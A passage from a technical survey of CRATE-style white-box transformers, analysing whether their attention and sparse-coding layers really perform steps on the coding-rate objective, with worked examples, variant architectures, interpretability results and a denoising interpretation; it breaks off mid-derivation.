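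$$Z^{\ell+1/2}=Z^\ell+W\begin{bmatrix}H_1\\ \vdots\\ H_K\end{bmatrix}.$$

This contains two more design choices. The factor on the old tokens is 1 instead of $1-\beta\kappa$, and a learned $d\times Kp$ matrix $W$ replaces the derived output matrix, which is a multiple of $[U_1,\dots,U_K]$. Yu and colleagues introduced $W$ because it made training much faster.

### The sign objection

The first of the two terms in the approximate gradient shrinks all the tokens by the same factor, without exchanging information between them. The second contains all the attention. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) point out in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* that the second term alone has the wrong sign for descent. A layer that keeps the attention but omits the shrinking therefore raises the coding rate it was designed to lower.

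A single token with one entry shows this. With $\beta=1$, the coding rate is $\tfrac12\log(1+z^2)$ and its exact gradient is $z/(1+z^2)$. The two-term series replaces the gradient with $z-z^3$, and the second term alone is $-z^3$. The table shows the result of a step of size 0.5.

| Starting value | Exact gradient | Two-term series | Second term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |
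| 2 | 1.8 | 5 | 6 |

For a token starting at 0.5, the exact step lowers the coding rate from 0.112 to 0.043, and the two-term series lowers it to 0.047. The second term alone raises it to 0.137. Applying the softmax does not prevent the increase. A lone token's attention weight on itself is 1, so adding half the attention output moves the token from 0.5 to 0.75.

In the second row, $z=2$ gives $\beta z^2=4$, so the Neumann series diverges and even the two-term gradient has the wrong sign.

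Hu and colleagues explain the error through the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $I+\beta X_k^\top X_k$. $R^c$ is half the sum of their logarithms. The two-term series replaces $\log\lambda$ with $(\lambda-1)-\tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2$, which is a lower bound when $\lambda\ge1$. Descent on the quadratic part alone makes the eigenvalues grow. The descent proofs for the Hopfield and pairwise energies relied on upper bounds that equal the energy at the current state. The bound here lies below $R^c$ and equals it only when the projected tokens are zero, so lowering the bound does not guarantee that $R^c$ decreases.

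A test of the update used a stack of 12 attention layers without feed-forward blocks. The input was 196 random Gaussian tokens of width 384. Each layer had 6 heads with random orthonormal bases, a step size of 1 and $\beta=1$. At every layer, $R^c$ was higher after the update than before, measured with the same bases.

In the same setting, a step along the exact gradient lowered $R^c$, but a step using the two-term series raised it, so restoring the missing first term would not have been enough. The eigenvalue condition explains the increase. If the token entries had variance 1, the nonzero eigenvalues of $X_k^\top X_k$ in the first layer would lie roughly between 36 and 484, far above the limit of 1 for convergence. The original step therefore has two faults, the omitted term and the use of a series where it does not converge.

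Hu and colleagues then defined three variants of CRATE, which differ in how they combine the outputs of the heads:

- CRATE-C, for "conceptual", uses the derived output matrices and computes $Z+\kappa\beta^2\sum_kU_kH_k$.
- CRATE-N, for "negative", computes $Z-\kappa\beta^2\sum_kU_kH_k$, so that the update should lower $R^c$.
- CRATE-T, for "transpose", adds $\kappa\beta^2[U_1,\dots,U_K]^\top$ times the stacked head outputs. This is possible when $Kp=d$, because the matrix is then square.

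CRATE-N corrects the direction of the step but is not the gradient step either, because it also omits the first term and keeps the softmax. CRATE-T has no derivation. Hu and colleagues tried several output matrices that add no parameters, including the identity and a fixed random matrix, and chose the one that gave the highest accuracy. With the three variants and the original CRATE, one can compare how closely a network follows the objective with how well it performs.

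### How far the longer derivation answers the objection

In the longer version of the CRATE paper, Yu and colleagues give the formula with the factor $1-\beta\kappa$, which contains the first-order term. The shorter paper has the same factor. The derivation therefore keeps the term, which is lost in the step from the formula to the network.

With a suitable step size, a layer that followed the full formula would give the feed-forward block the same input as one that computed $Z+M$, where $M=\sum_kU_kH_k$ is the combined attention output. When $\beta=1$ and $\kappa=\tfrac12$, the formula gives $\tfrac12Z+\tfrac12M$, exactly half of $Z+M$. CRATE normalises the tokens before the feed-forward block, which removes the factor of two.

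Whether the objection matters depends on whether token lengths should count. If the subspaces are perpendicular and together span the space, the first-order part of $R^c$ is $\tfrac\beta2\|Z\|^2$, which depends only on the token lengths. If normalisation also fixes those lengths, this part is constant, and the second-order part alone determines whether the approximate objective rises or falls.

An example with two tokens shows the difference. The tokens are $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$, and there is a single head whose subspace is the whole plane. Each token attends to itself with weight 0.673 and to the other with weight 0.327, so the attention outputs are $(0.8,0.207)$ and $(0.8,-0.207)$. The last column of the table gives $R^c$ after rescaling each token to length 1.

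| Update ($\beta=1$, $\kappa=\tfrac12$) | $R^c$ | $R^c$ at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Full formula, $\tfrac12Z+\tfrac12M$ | 0.553 | 0.647 |
| CRATE-C, $Z+\tfrac12M$ | 1.022 | 0.662 |
| CRATE-N, $Z-\tfrac12M$ | 0.339 | 0.687 |

Adding the attention output raises $R^c$ because it makes the tokens longer. It also turns them towards each other, which lowers $R^c$ once their lengths are restored. CRATE-N shortens the tokens and turns them away from each other. Hu and colleagues are right about the update as written, which has no normalisation. In a network that normalises its tokens, the original sign may still lower the coding rate of the normalised tokens that the next block uses. Measuring $R^c$ before normalisation can therefore give the opposite result from measuring it after.

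This defence doesn't restore a general guarantee, because even the full formula can raise $R^c$. For tokens at 2 and 1 on a line, again with $\beta=1$ and $\kappa=\tfrac12$, the shorter token gives a weight of 0.731 to the longer one and moves towards it. The tokens end at 1.94 and 1.37, and $R^c$ rises from 0.896 to 0.946. The formula also multiplies a lone token in a one-dimensional subspace by $1+\beta\kappa(\beta-1)$, so the token shrinks for $\beta<1$, stays the same for $\beta=1$ and grows for $\beta>1$. The exact gradient would shrink it in all three cases, if the step is not too long.

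### What a learned output matrix can change

The learned matrix $W$ can reverse the sign, in all heads or only some. If training made $W$ a negative multiple of $[U_1,\dots,U_K]$, CRATE would become CRATE-N. But $W$ cannot in general supply the missing first-order term, because that term is a multiple of the token itself and $W$ acts on weighted averages of all the tokens. Such an average is close to the token only when almost all of the token's attention weight is on itself.

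Training can use the extra matrix $W$ to correct the sign, but it may not do so, since the usual loss does not directly reward lowering $R^c$. Hu and colleagues write that the matrix "contaminates the framework and sacrifices the mathematical interpretability". That is a fair description of the derivation, because a free $W$ has no fixed relation to the gradient. But $R^c$ can still be computed, since it depends only on the tokens and the bases $U_k$. One can therefore test a trained layer by computing the inner product of the exact gradient of $R^c$ with the block's update. If it is negative, a short enough step in the direction of the update lowers $R^c$, whatever $W$ is. To check the full-length step, one has to compare $R^c$ before and after the layer.

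In their 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues extend the derivation to models that process tokens from left to right. For token $i$, they take an optimisation step on the coding rate of the first $i$ tokens and update only $z_i$. This produces the same attention formula with the later tokens masked out, and it keeps the factor $1-\beta\kappa$. Keeping this factor answers Hu and colleagues' complaint about the missing term. It does not solve the problem of the diverging series or justify layers built with a factor of 1.

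The causal version also gives each token its own objective, as in Xu and colleagues' conditional energies, so the steps together need not lower the coding rate of the whole sequence. The tied weights save memory during text generation, because each head stores a single projected vector for every earlier token, whereas an ordinary Transformer stores both a key and a value.

### A version without pairwise comparisons

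The exact gradient can be written in a second way:

$$X_k(I+\beta X_k^\top X_k)^{-1}=(I+\beta X_kX_k^\top)^{-1}X_k.$$

The left-hand side contains an $n\times n$ matrix of inner products between tokens, while the right-hand side contains a $p\times p$ matrix that describes how the coordinates vary together across the tokens. CRATE approximates the left-hand form, so its layers compare every token with every other, which takes computation that grows with the square of $n$. An approximation of the right-hand form can avoid these comparisons.

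Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Token Statistics Transformer*, derived a layer of this second kind, though from a slightly different objective. They return to the version of rate reduction with groups, and let token $j$ belong to group $k$ with weight $\pi_{jk}$, where the weights of each token sum to one. With $n_k=\sum_j\pi_{jk}$, the rate to be lowered is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{n_k}{n}\log\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{n_k\varepsilon^2}\,Z\operatorname{Diag}(\pi_k)Z^\top\Big).$$

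Their main tool is an upper bound on functions of a matrix's eigenvalues. For the log-determinant, it amounts to Hadamard's inequality, which states that the determinant of a positive semidefinite matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere has determinant 3.75, while its diagonal entries multiply to 4. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the matrix diagonal, with entries 2.5 and 1.5, and the bound is then exact. Rotation doesn't change the determinant, so one can choose the basis that makes the bound exact.

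Wu and colleagues use a learned orthogonal matrix $U_k$ as the basis for each group. The determinant then gives way to a sum over coordinates, which needs only the mean squares

$$m_{ki}=\frac1{n_k}\sum_j\pi_{jk}\,(U_k^\top z_j)_i^2.$$

With the weights $\pi_{jk}$ fixed, a gradient step of size $\tau$ on the bound is

$$z_j\;\to\;z_j-\frac{\tau}{n}\sum_k\pi_{jk}\,U_kD_kU_k^\top z_j,$$

where $D_k$ is diagonal with entries $(d/\varepsilon^2)/(1+(d/\varepsilon^2)m_{ki})$. The layer has no matrix inverse, no infinite series and no matrix of scores. It computes one number for each coordinate in each head and uses it to rescale that coordinate. The time and memory it needs grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

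For example, in one group with $d/\varepsilon^2=1$ and $\tau/n=0.5$, the tokens might have a mean square of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another. The entries of $D_k$ are then 0.2 and 0.8, so the step multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0.6. The step shrinks tokens more along directions where their mean square is small, which compresses them towards a subspace. The minus sign in the step comes from the gradient.

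The derivation also involves approximations. The bound equals the true rate only when $U_k$ lines up with the main directions of group $k$, which would require a new basis for every input. Wu and colleagues keep the learned basis and expect the layers to turn the tokens towards it. When the basis isn't aligned, lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the true rate. With only one group, the true rate cannot rise if the step is moderate, because every token is multiplied by the same matrix, which lengthens no vector. This argument doesn't apply to several groups, because different tokens then undergo different transformations.

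The network also computes the memberships from the bases. According to Buchanan and colleagues, it sets $\pi_{jk}$ with a softmax over the heads, using the scores $\|U_k^\top z_j\|^2/(2\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a learned temperature. The memberships therefore depend on the tokens, but the gradient step treats them as constants. In practice the matrices $U_k$ have size $d\times p$, and training doesn't keep their columns perpendicular. The upper bound holds for matrices of this size only if the columns are orthonormal and their span contains all the tokens of the group.

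Wu and colleagues interpret their results as challenging the belief that attention has to compare pairs of tokens. The results also matter for CRATE, because designers can derive a layer with pairwise scores or one without them from closely related objectives, depending on which approximation they choose. The coding rate therefore cannot by itself explain why Transformers compare pairs of tokens.

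### Separating memberships from subspaces

In the Token Statistics Transformer, $U_k$ both assigns tokens to group $k$ and compresses them, so a badly learned basis also puts the wrong tokens in the group. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, January 2026) separates the two tasks. It computes the memberships with a learned linear map of the tokens and replaces the separate bases with one shared matrix $S$. Each head selects part of $S$ using a threshold that sets small membership weights to zero and makes the remaining ones sum to one.

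The rest of the layer follows Wu and colleagues' gradient step, including the explicit minus sign. The memberships and the selected bases now both depend on the tokens, so treating them as constants is a larger approximation than before. In the published code, the network averages the memberships over all the tokens before applying the threshold, so it switches a head off for the whole image rather than for single tokens. A learned linear layer follows the minus sign, so training can reverse the direction of the step, as $W$ can in CRATE.

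Liu and colleagues state a theorem that their objective always gives a larger rate reduction than the Token Statistics Transformer's. In a short proof, they argue that selecting a basis sparsely and using smaller membership weights make the compression term smaller. This is a weak argument for the layer because it compares two ways of measuring the same tokens, so the case for separating memberships from subspaces has to come from experiments. If every basis were zero, for example, the compression term would vanish and the rate reduction would be larger still, although no token would have moved.

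### Adding signal and subtracting noise

Huang (2026), in *PRISM*, uses two sets of subspaces, with bases $U_{s,k}$ for signal and $U_{n,k}$ for noise. The objective is the coding rate in the signal subspaces minus $\lambda$ times the rate in the noise subspaces, and each layer tries to increase it. If $A(U)=UU^\top Z\operatorname{softmax}(Z^\top UU^\top Z/\sqrt p)$ is the output of a head with tied weights, the update is

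$$Z\;\to\;Z+\eta\sum_k\big[A(U_{s,k})-\lambda A(U_{n,k})\big].$$

The layer thus adds the output of the signal heads and subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of the output of the noise heads. In Huang's experiment on simple stories, $\lambda$ rose from 0.01 to 0.1 during training, so the noise heads had at most a tenth of the weight of the signal heads.

The two coding rates don't determine what counts as signal. For text, Huang treats long-range dependencies as signal and local syntax as noise, and builds this distinction into the position encoding. Rotary encodings mark positions by rotating queries and keys at a range of speeds. The signal heads use a base of $10{,}000\pi$, which gives slower rotations than the noise heads' base of $10{,}000/\pi$. Any specialisation of the heads may therefore come from the encoding as much as from the objective.

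Huang's derivation follows Yu and colleagues in replacing the gradient of a log-determinant with softmax attention, but it adds attention to raise a coding rate, whereas CRATE adds it to lower one. For tokens whose lengths are free to change, Hu and colleagues' test supports Huang's version, in which adding attention raises the rate. In the example with two tokens of fixed length, adding attention lowered the rate, as Yu and colleagues intended.

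## The feed-forward block as sparse coding

In CRATE, attention works only on the subspace coding rate $R^c$. This leaves two terms of sparse rate reduction for the second half of the layer, which should lower

$$\lambda\|Z\|_0-R(Z),$$

where $\|Z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries. Since rotating the tokens and the subspaces together leaves the coding rates unchanged, Yu and colleagues need the penalty to line up the groups of tokens with the coordinate axes, which makes the code more compact and later processing easier.

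### From the penalty to a ReLU layer

The gradient of $R$ contains a matrix inverse, as the gradient of $R^c$ does. To avoid computing it, Yu and colleagues try to keep $R$ constant and reduce only the penalty. They assume a $d\times d$ dictionary $D$ with nearly perpendicular atoms of length 1, so that $D^\top D\approx I$, and look for new tokens that satisfy $Z^{\ell+1/2}\approx DZ^{\ell+1}$. Then

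$$R(Z^{\ell+1/2})\approx R(DZ^{\ell+1})\approx R(Z^{\ell+1}),$$

because $R$ depends only on the inner products between tokens, and an orthogonal matrix preserves them. Among the codes that reproduce the old tokens, the layer can therefore choose the sparsest without lowering $R$.

As in the full objective, they replace the count of non-zero entries with the sum of absolute values, and they allow a small reconstruction error. They also require the entries to be non-negative, so that each entry gives the amount of one atom in the token. The result is a non-negative LASSO, a least-squares problem with a penalty on absolute values:

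$$\min_{A\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|Z^{\ell+1/2}-DA\|^2+\lambda\|A\|_1 .$$

The block takes one ISTA step on this problem, with the tokens themselves as the first guess at the code. For a single token $z$, the output is

$$\operatorname{ReLU}\big(z-\eta D^\top(Dz-z)-\eta\lambda\mathbf 1\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones.

For example, let the atoms be $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, and let the token equal the first atom. Its code is $(1,0)$, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the LASSO solution is $(0.9,0)$. A single step of size 1 reaches this solution from any starting point because $D$ is exactly orthogonal.

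### Testing the premises

The attention step is not designed to raise $R$, so if the block keeps $R$ constant, no part of the layer is designed to raise the term that should prevent collapse.

When $D$ is square and orthogonal, $z=Da$ has exactly one solution, $a=D^\top z$, so there is no sparser exact code to find. Any gain in sparsity has to come from learning $D$ during training or from the reconstruction error that the LASSO allows.

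Nothing in the published code keeps $D$ orthogonal. Its entries start as random numbers with variance $2/d$, which gives $D^\top D$ eigenvalues from about 0 to 8, but the argument requires them all to be near 1. Incoherent atoms, meaning that any two are nearly perpendicular, are not enough. The inner products of 384 random atoms of length 1 are typically about 0.05, but the matrix they form still doubles the length of some vectors and shrinks others almost to zero. Yu and colleagues plot the inner products of the attention bases $U_k$ in a small trained model and find them approximately incoherent. But $D$ is a different matrix, and testing whether it is close to orthogonal would mean computing the eigenvalues of $D^\top D$ in each trained layer.

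The sign constraint conflicts with the assumption that the code reproduces the token. Non-negative combinations of two perpendicular atoms cover only a quarter of the plane, and each further dimension halves the share. If $D$ is the identity, the best code for the token $(-1,0.5)$ is $(0,0.4)$, which loses the larger entry. The constraint can lower or raise $R$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible threshold, the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ become $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, and $R$ falls from 0.549 to 0.347. But the tokens $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ become perpendicular, and once normalisation restores their lengths, $R$ rises from 0.549 to 0.693. So the ReLU can separate tokens, though the derivation does not rely on this.

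Whether one step is enough depends on its size. The published code sets both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1. For an orthogonal $D$ the step is then

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(0.9\,z+0.1\,D^\top z-0.01),$$

which leaves the token mostly as it was. In the example above it gives $(0.81,0.53)$, and the second entry would need 19 steps to reach zero. Training could compensate by lengthening the atoms. At a length of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, a single step of size 0.1 solves the problem exactly.

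These settings also make the penalty very weak. After normalisation, token entries have a typical size of 1, and about half of them are negative. In an untrained first layer, the ReLU sets about half of the entries to zero whatever $\lambda$ is, and a threshold of 0.01 zeroes only about another 0.5% of them. Most of the zeros in such a layer therefore come from the sign constraint, though training can change these shares.

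The sparse-coding step does not account for $R^c$, which attention has just lowered. Suppose the subspaces are the two diagonals of the plane and both tokens are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Rotating the tokens to $(1,0)$ lowers the sum of absolute values from 2.83 to 2 and leaves $R$ at 0.549, but it raises $R^c$ from 0.347 to 0.405. The next layer can reverse this increase only if its learned subspaces have rotated in the same way.

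### A stricter derivation

Yu and colleagues concede that their choice of the LASSO has no rigorous justification, and in an appendix they derive a similar block directly from $\lambda\|Z\|_1-R(Z)$. They bound $-R$ from above by a quadratic bowl and take a proximal step from its lowest point. If the tokens that leave the attention block all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the new tokens are

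$$\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\Big(1+\frac{4}{9(1+\alpha)}\Big)D^\top Z^{\ell+1/2}-\frac{4\lambda}{9\alpha}\mathbf 1\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2},$$

for any orthogonal $D$. This block has no residual connection, because it replaces the token with a rotated copy.

The derivation does include a step that raises $R$, the factor in front of $D^\top Z^{\ell+1/2}$, which equals 1.22 for $\alpha=1$. But this factor lengthens all the tokens equally, so the next normalisation removes it. Nothing more happens because the derivation assumes that the tokens are perpendicular, and perpendicular tokens already have the highest possible $R$ among tokens of length 1. This assumption is also strange straight after attention, which tends to pull tokens together. Yu and colleagues suggest extending the argument to nearly perpendicular tokens, which would add further normalisation to the layer.

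### One matrix where an ordinary block has two

Since the ISTA step starts from the token, all of its linear terms combine:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(Mz-\eta\lambda\mathbf 1),\qquad M=I+\eta D^\top-\eta D^\top D.$$

CRATE's sparse-coding block is a single linear map followed by a ReLU. An ordinary feed-forward block, $z+W_2\,\sigma(W_1^\top z)$, has two independent linear maps with a non-linear function $\sigma$ between them. If its hidden layer has $4d$ entries, it has $8d^2$ weights, compared with $d^2$ in CRATE's block.

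The zeros are also in different places. In an ordinary block, any zeros are in the hidden layer, $\sigma(W_1^\top z)$. The output hardly ever contains exact zeros, because each entry is the old entry plus a sum over the whole hidden layer. In CRATE, the tokens contain zeros, but only until the next layer, which begins by subtracting each token's mean, on the residual path as well. This turns all of a token's zeros into the same non-zero number before the learned factors and offsets are applied.

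### What CRATE-α changes

The small block became a problem when researchers tried to enlarge CRATE. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* suggests that a square dictionary limits what the block can express and that one step with an orthogonal dictionary may sparsify poorly. Its version, CRATE-α, makes three changes.

The first is an overcomplete dictionary, with $4d$ atoms for tokens of length $d$. The code $a$ is now a separate, longer vector. It starts at zero and takes two steps:

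$$a_1=\operatorname{ReLU}(\eta D^\top z-\eta\lambda\mathbf 1),\qquad a_2=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(a_1-\eta D^\top(Da_1-z)-\eta\lambda\mathbf 1\big).$$

The block then outputs $Da_2$. A larger dictionary can contain an atom and its negative, which removes the conflict with the sign constraint. With the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, the token $(-1,0.5)$ has the LASSO code $(0,0.4,0.9,0)$, which reconstructs it as $(-0.9,0.4)$. This change raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3 percentage points.

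It also breaks the original argument. At least three quarters of the eigenvalues of $D^\top D$ are now zero, so $D^\top D$ cannot be close to the identity, and $R$ may differ between the codes and the tokens. More importantly, the layer now outputs $Da_2$, a generally dense reconstruction of the token, instead of the sparse code. If the block solved its LASSO well with a small $\lambda$, its output would be almost the same as its input. Such a block can remove noise from a token but does not make it sparse.

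The second change replaces $D$ in the output with an independent matrix $\widehat D$, which added 2.0 points. $\widehat Da_2$ need not resemble $z$, so the last reason to expect a stable $R$ disappears. The third adds a residual connection, for another 0.7 points, and the block becomes

$$z+\widehat D\,a_2 .$$

With the original $D$, a good reconstruction would merely have doubled the token, so this connection makes sense only because $\widehat D$ is free.

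Like an ordinary feed-forward block, the new block has $8d^2$ weights. If it stopped after the first step, it would compute $z+\widehat D\operatorname{ReLU}(\eta D^\top z-\eta\lambda\mathbf 1)$, which is an ordinary ReLU block with a constant offset. The only real difference is the second step, which makes similar atoms suppress one another, as in LISTA. Yang and colleagues maintain that their changes preserve the model's mathematical interpretability. This is true of the hidden code, which still results from two steps on a LASSO problem, but not of the layer as a step on sparse rate reduction, since nothing now requires the output to have more zeros or a higher $R$ than the input. Each change brought the block closer to the ordinary design and raised accuracy.

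### Sparsity with and without the objective

Yu and colleagues measured the share of non-zero entries at the output of every ISTA block in the original CRATE-Small, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The share fell from layer to layer in most cases but rose at the last layer. They attribute the rise to the linear classifier that follows. Models of other sizes behaved similarly. A ReLU produces zeros in any network, but an untrained CRATE did not become sparser with depth in the same way, so the trend comes from training.

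Sparsity need not come from the sparse-coding objective. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that the hidden layers of ordinary Transformers, which are not derived from a sparsity penalty, are sparse too. The effect appeared in language and vision models, at every depth, and on both training data and new data. Larger models, with more layers and wider hidden layers, had a smaller percentage of non-zero activations. The effect also appeared in some networks that are not Transformers, including simple two-layer ones.

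Sparsity emerged even when Li and colleagues trained models on random labels or random inputs. Sparse activations are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the structure of its data, and CRATE's falling counts are weak evidence that its objective causes the sparsity. Sparsity can still be useful. When they kept only the few largest activations for each token, the models became less sensitive to noisy training data and more robust to corrupted inputs, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

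Counting zeros works for ReLU networks, but many language models use smooth functions instead, such as GELU and SiLU. GELU multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and SiLU multiplies $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both return exactly zero only at $x=0$. At $x=-3$, GELU gives $-0.004$ and SiLU gives $-0.14$. The measured sparsity of such a layer therefore depends on how small an activation's absolute value must be to count as zero.

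### Are the neurons easier to interpret?

Researchers hope that sparse coding will make each hidden entry, or neuron, respond to a single recognisable feature of the text. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, tested this by training CRATE language models with 1 to 12 layers and comparing them with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. Their block uses the overcomplete dictionary and two ISTA steps, but outputs $Da_2$ without a second dictionary or a residual connection.

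An automatic test scores each neuron using two language models. The first reads passages in which the neuron is active and writes a short explanation of what activates it. The second receives only this explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The test has three versions. Two come from OpenAI and use 64-token passages; one mixes strongly activating passages with random ones, and the other uses only random ones. The third comes from Anthropic and uses 8-token passages, which favours neurons that are rarely active. The table gives scores averaged over neurons and multiplied by 100, with CRATE first and GPT-2 second.

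| Layers | Top and random passages | Random passages only | Short passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scores higher than GPT-2 at every depth except one layer, where GPT-2 scores higher on all three tests. Bai and Ma emphasise a 103 per cent improvement, the six-layer result on random passages, but the percentage is large mainly because GPT-2's score is low. All the scores are low in absolute terms, since a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance. With 12 layers, the differences on two of the tests are under half a point, while the scores of individual layers within each model typically vary by 3 to 5 points. CRATE's clearest advantage is on random passages,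 where its neurons more reliably stay inactive when the text is irrelevant.

The choice of predicting model also affects the results. Bai and Ma used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to save computation, and repeated some tests with the 70-billion version. With the larger model, CRATE's lead on the first test shrank from 3.4 points to about 0.2 for two-layer networks, but changed little for six-layer networks, from 1.9 to 1.7.

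Bai and Ma also compared CRATE with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained afterwards to rewrite a model's activations as sparse combinations of many features. On GPT-2 models with up to three layers, the autoencoder did worse than CRATE on long passages, where its features are almost always inactive, but better on short ones. On short passages, adding an autoencoder raised GPT-2's score by 38.1 points and CRATE's by 34.8. Bai and Ma read the smaller gain as a sign that CRATE's representation was already better. But both gains are far larger than the difference between the two architectures, so on this test building sparse coding into the model achieves little of what an autoencoder does. CRATE does have the advantage of needing no extra training, and researchers can change its neurons directly, without the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

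CRATE is also a weaker language model than GPT-2, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.11 when both have three layers. To check whether poor prediction by itself makes neurons easier to explain, Bai and Ma scored a CRATE model halfway through training and found it less interpretable than the finished one. They also compared a 12-layer CRATE with a 6-layer GPT-2, each with about 81 million parameters, and CRATE scored higher on all three interpretability tests. These checks make lower accuracy and smaller size less likely explanations for CRATE's higher scores. They do not isolate the effect of sparse coding, because the two architectures also differ in their attention weights and residual connections. Varying only $\lambda$ would be a more direct test.

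CRATE's measured activations are denser than GPT-2's, which further complicates the explanation. Bai and Ma respond that GPT-2's sparse activations are only an intermediate result, while CRATE's are the representation itself. Their own formula contradicts this, because the next layer receives $Da_2$, not $a_2$. Both measurements are therefore of a hidden layer, and since CRATE's is denser, a larger share of inactive neurons cannot be why its neurons are easier to explain.

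## Denoising and its relation to compression

The coding-rate derivation of CRATE does not explain the softmax, which Yu and colleagues added as a design choice. They also describe the attention block as removing noise. Tokens that lie on a few low-dimensional subspaces take few bits to store, and noise that pushes them off the subspaces increases the number of bits needed. The same step may therefore both remove the noise and compress the tokens.

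### The best estimate of a clean vector

Suppose we observe $z=c+\sigma w$, where $c$ is a clean vector and the entries of $w$ are independent standard normal variables. Denoising means estimating $c$ from $z$. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean of $c$ given $z$, and Tweedie's formula expresses it through the density $q$ of the noisy vectors:

$$\mathbb E[c\mid z]=z+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log q(z).$$

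The gradient of $\log q$ points towards places where noisy vectors are more common. The best estimate of the clean vector is a single gradient descent step of size $\sigma^2$ on the energy $-\log q$. This step has the same form as a residual layer, since it adds a correction to the old vector.

For example, let the clean vectors lie on the first axis of the plane, with a unit-variance Gaussian coordinate, and let the noise variance be 0.25 in each coordinate. The two noisy coordinates then have variances 1.25 and 0.25. At $z=(1.0,\,0.5)$ the gradient of $\log q$ is $(-1/1.25,\,-0.5/0.25)=(-0.8,\,-2)$, and the formula gives $(0.8,\,0)$. The second coordinate is all noise, so the formula sets it to zero. The first shrinks by a fifth because part of it is probably noise too. The mean squared error is 0.5 if we leave the vectors alone, 0.25 if we only project them onto the axis, and 0.2 if we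 also shrink them.

Repeating the step makes the estimate worse, moving it to $(0.64,\,0)$, then $(0.51,\,0)$, and eventually to zero, where this energy is lowest. A network that denoises over many layers must therefore assume less noise at each successive layer. Diffusion models work this way. They generate images by turning random noise into a picture in many small steps, each using the density for a slightly lower noise level. In the deterministic version that Yu and colleagues use, these steps would move $(1.0,\,0.5)$ to about $(0.89,\,0)$. These estimates are slightly worse on average, but they have the same variance as the clean data, whereas the best estimates have a variance of only 0.8.

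### Several subspaces

Now let each clean vector lie in one of $K$ equally likely subspaces of dimension $p$, with unit variance in every direction of its subspace. The best estimate becomes

$$\mathbb E[c\mid z]=\sum_{k=1}^K\pi_k\,\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\,U_kU_k^\top z,\qquad \pi_k\propto\exp\!\Big(\frac{\|U_k^\top z\|^2}{2\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)}\Big).$$

Each term is a shrunken projection onto one subspace, and $\pi_k$ is the probability that the vector came from that subspace. These probabilities are a softmax over the subspaces.

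If the subspaces are the two axes and the noise variance is again 0.25, the vector $(1.0,\,0.5)$ belongs to the first axis with probability 0.77. The estimate is $(0.61,\,0.09)$, which lies between the estimates for the two axes. With a noise variance of 0.01, the vector almost certainly belongs to the first axis, and the estimate is $(0.99,\,0)$. As the noise vanishes, the best denoiser projects each vector onto the nearest subspace.

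Yu and colleagues derive a version of this formula for weak noise, without the factor $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. They note that it resembles an attention block applied to a single token, with $U_k$ as the query, key and value matrix of head $k$. The resemblance is loose, because attention applies its softmax over tokens, so a single token has weight 1 in every head, whichever subspace it came from. If the subspaces are the two axes, attention maps the token $(1.0,\,0.5)$ to itself, and adding this output to the token doubles both the signal and the noise.

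A derivation that gets from one softmax to the other has to assume that tokens carry information about each other's subspaces. Usually it assumes that two tokens both belong to subspace $k$ if their projections onto it have a large inner product. A token then has large inner products with other tokens in the head for its own subspace and small ones in the other heads. But the softmax weights in each head always sum to one, so even a head for the wrong subspace returns a weighted average, and the derivation needs a separate argument that this average does little harm.

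### Why a denoiser would need other tokens

A more basic difficulty is that attention helps with denoising only if the tokens are correlated or the subspaces change from one input to the next. If the weights already contain the subspaces and the tokens are independent, the other tokens carry no information about $c$, so the best estimate of $c$ depends on $z$ alone and a feed-forward block could compute it.

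Smart and colleagues, who worked independently of Ma's group, studied the second case in their denoising experiment. Each prompt comes from a new random subspace, which the layer has to infer from the clean vectors $c_1,\dots,c_L$ that accompany the noisy vector $z$. If the clean vectors have variance $\sigma_0^2$ in every direction of the subspace, the average of $c_tc_t^\top$ approaches $\sigma_0^2$ times the projection onto it as $L$ grows. Substituting this average into the best estimate for a single subspace gives

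$$\hat c=\frac{1}{(\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2)L}\sum_{t=1}^L c_t\,(c_t^\top z),$$

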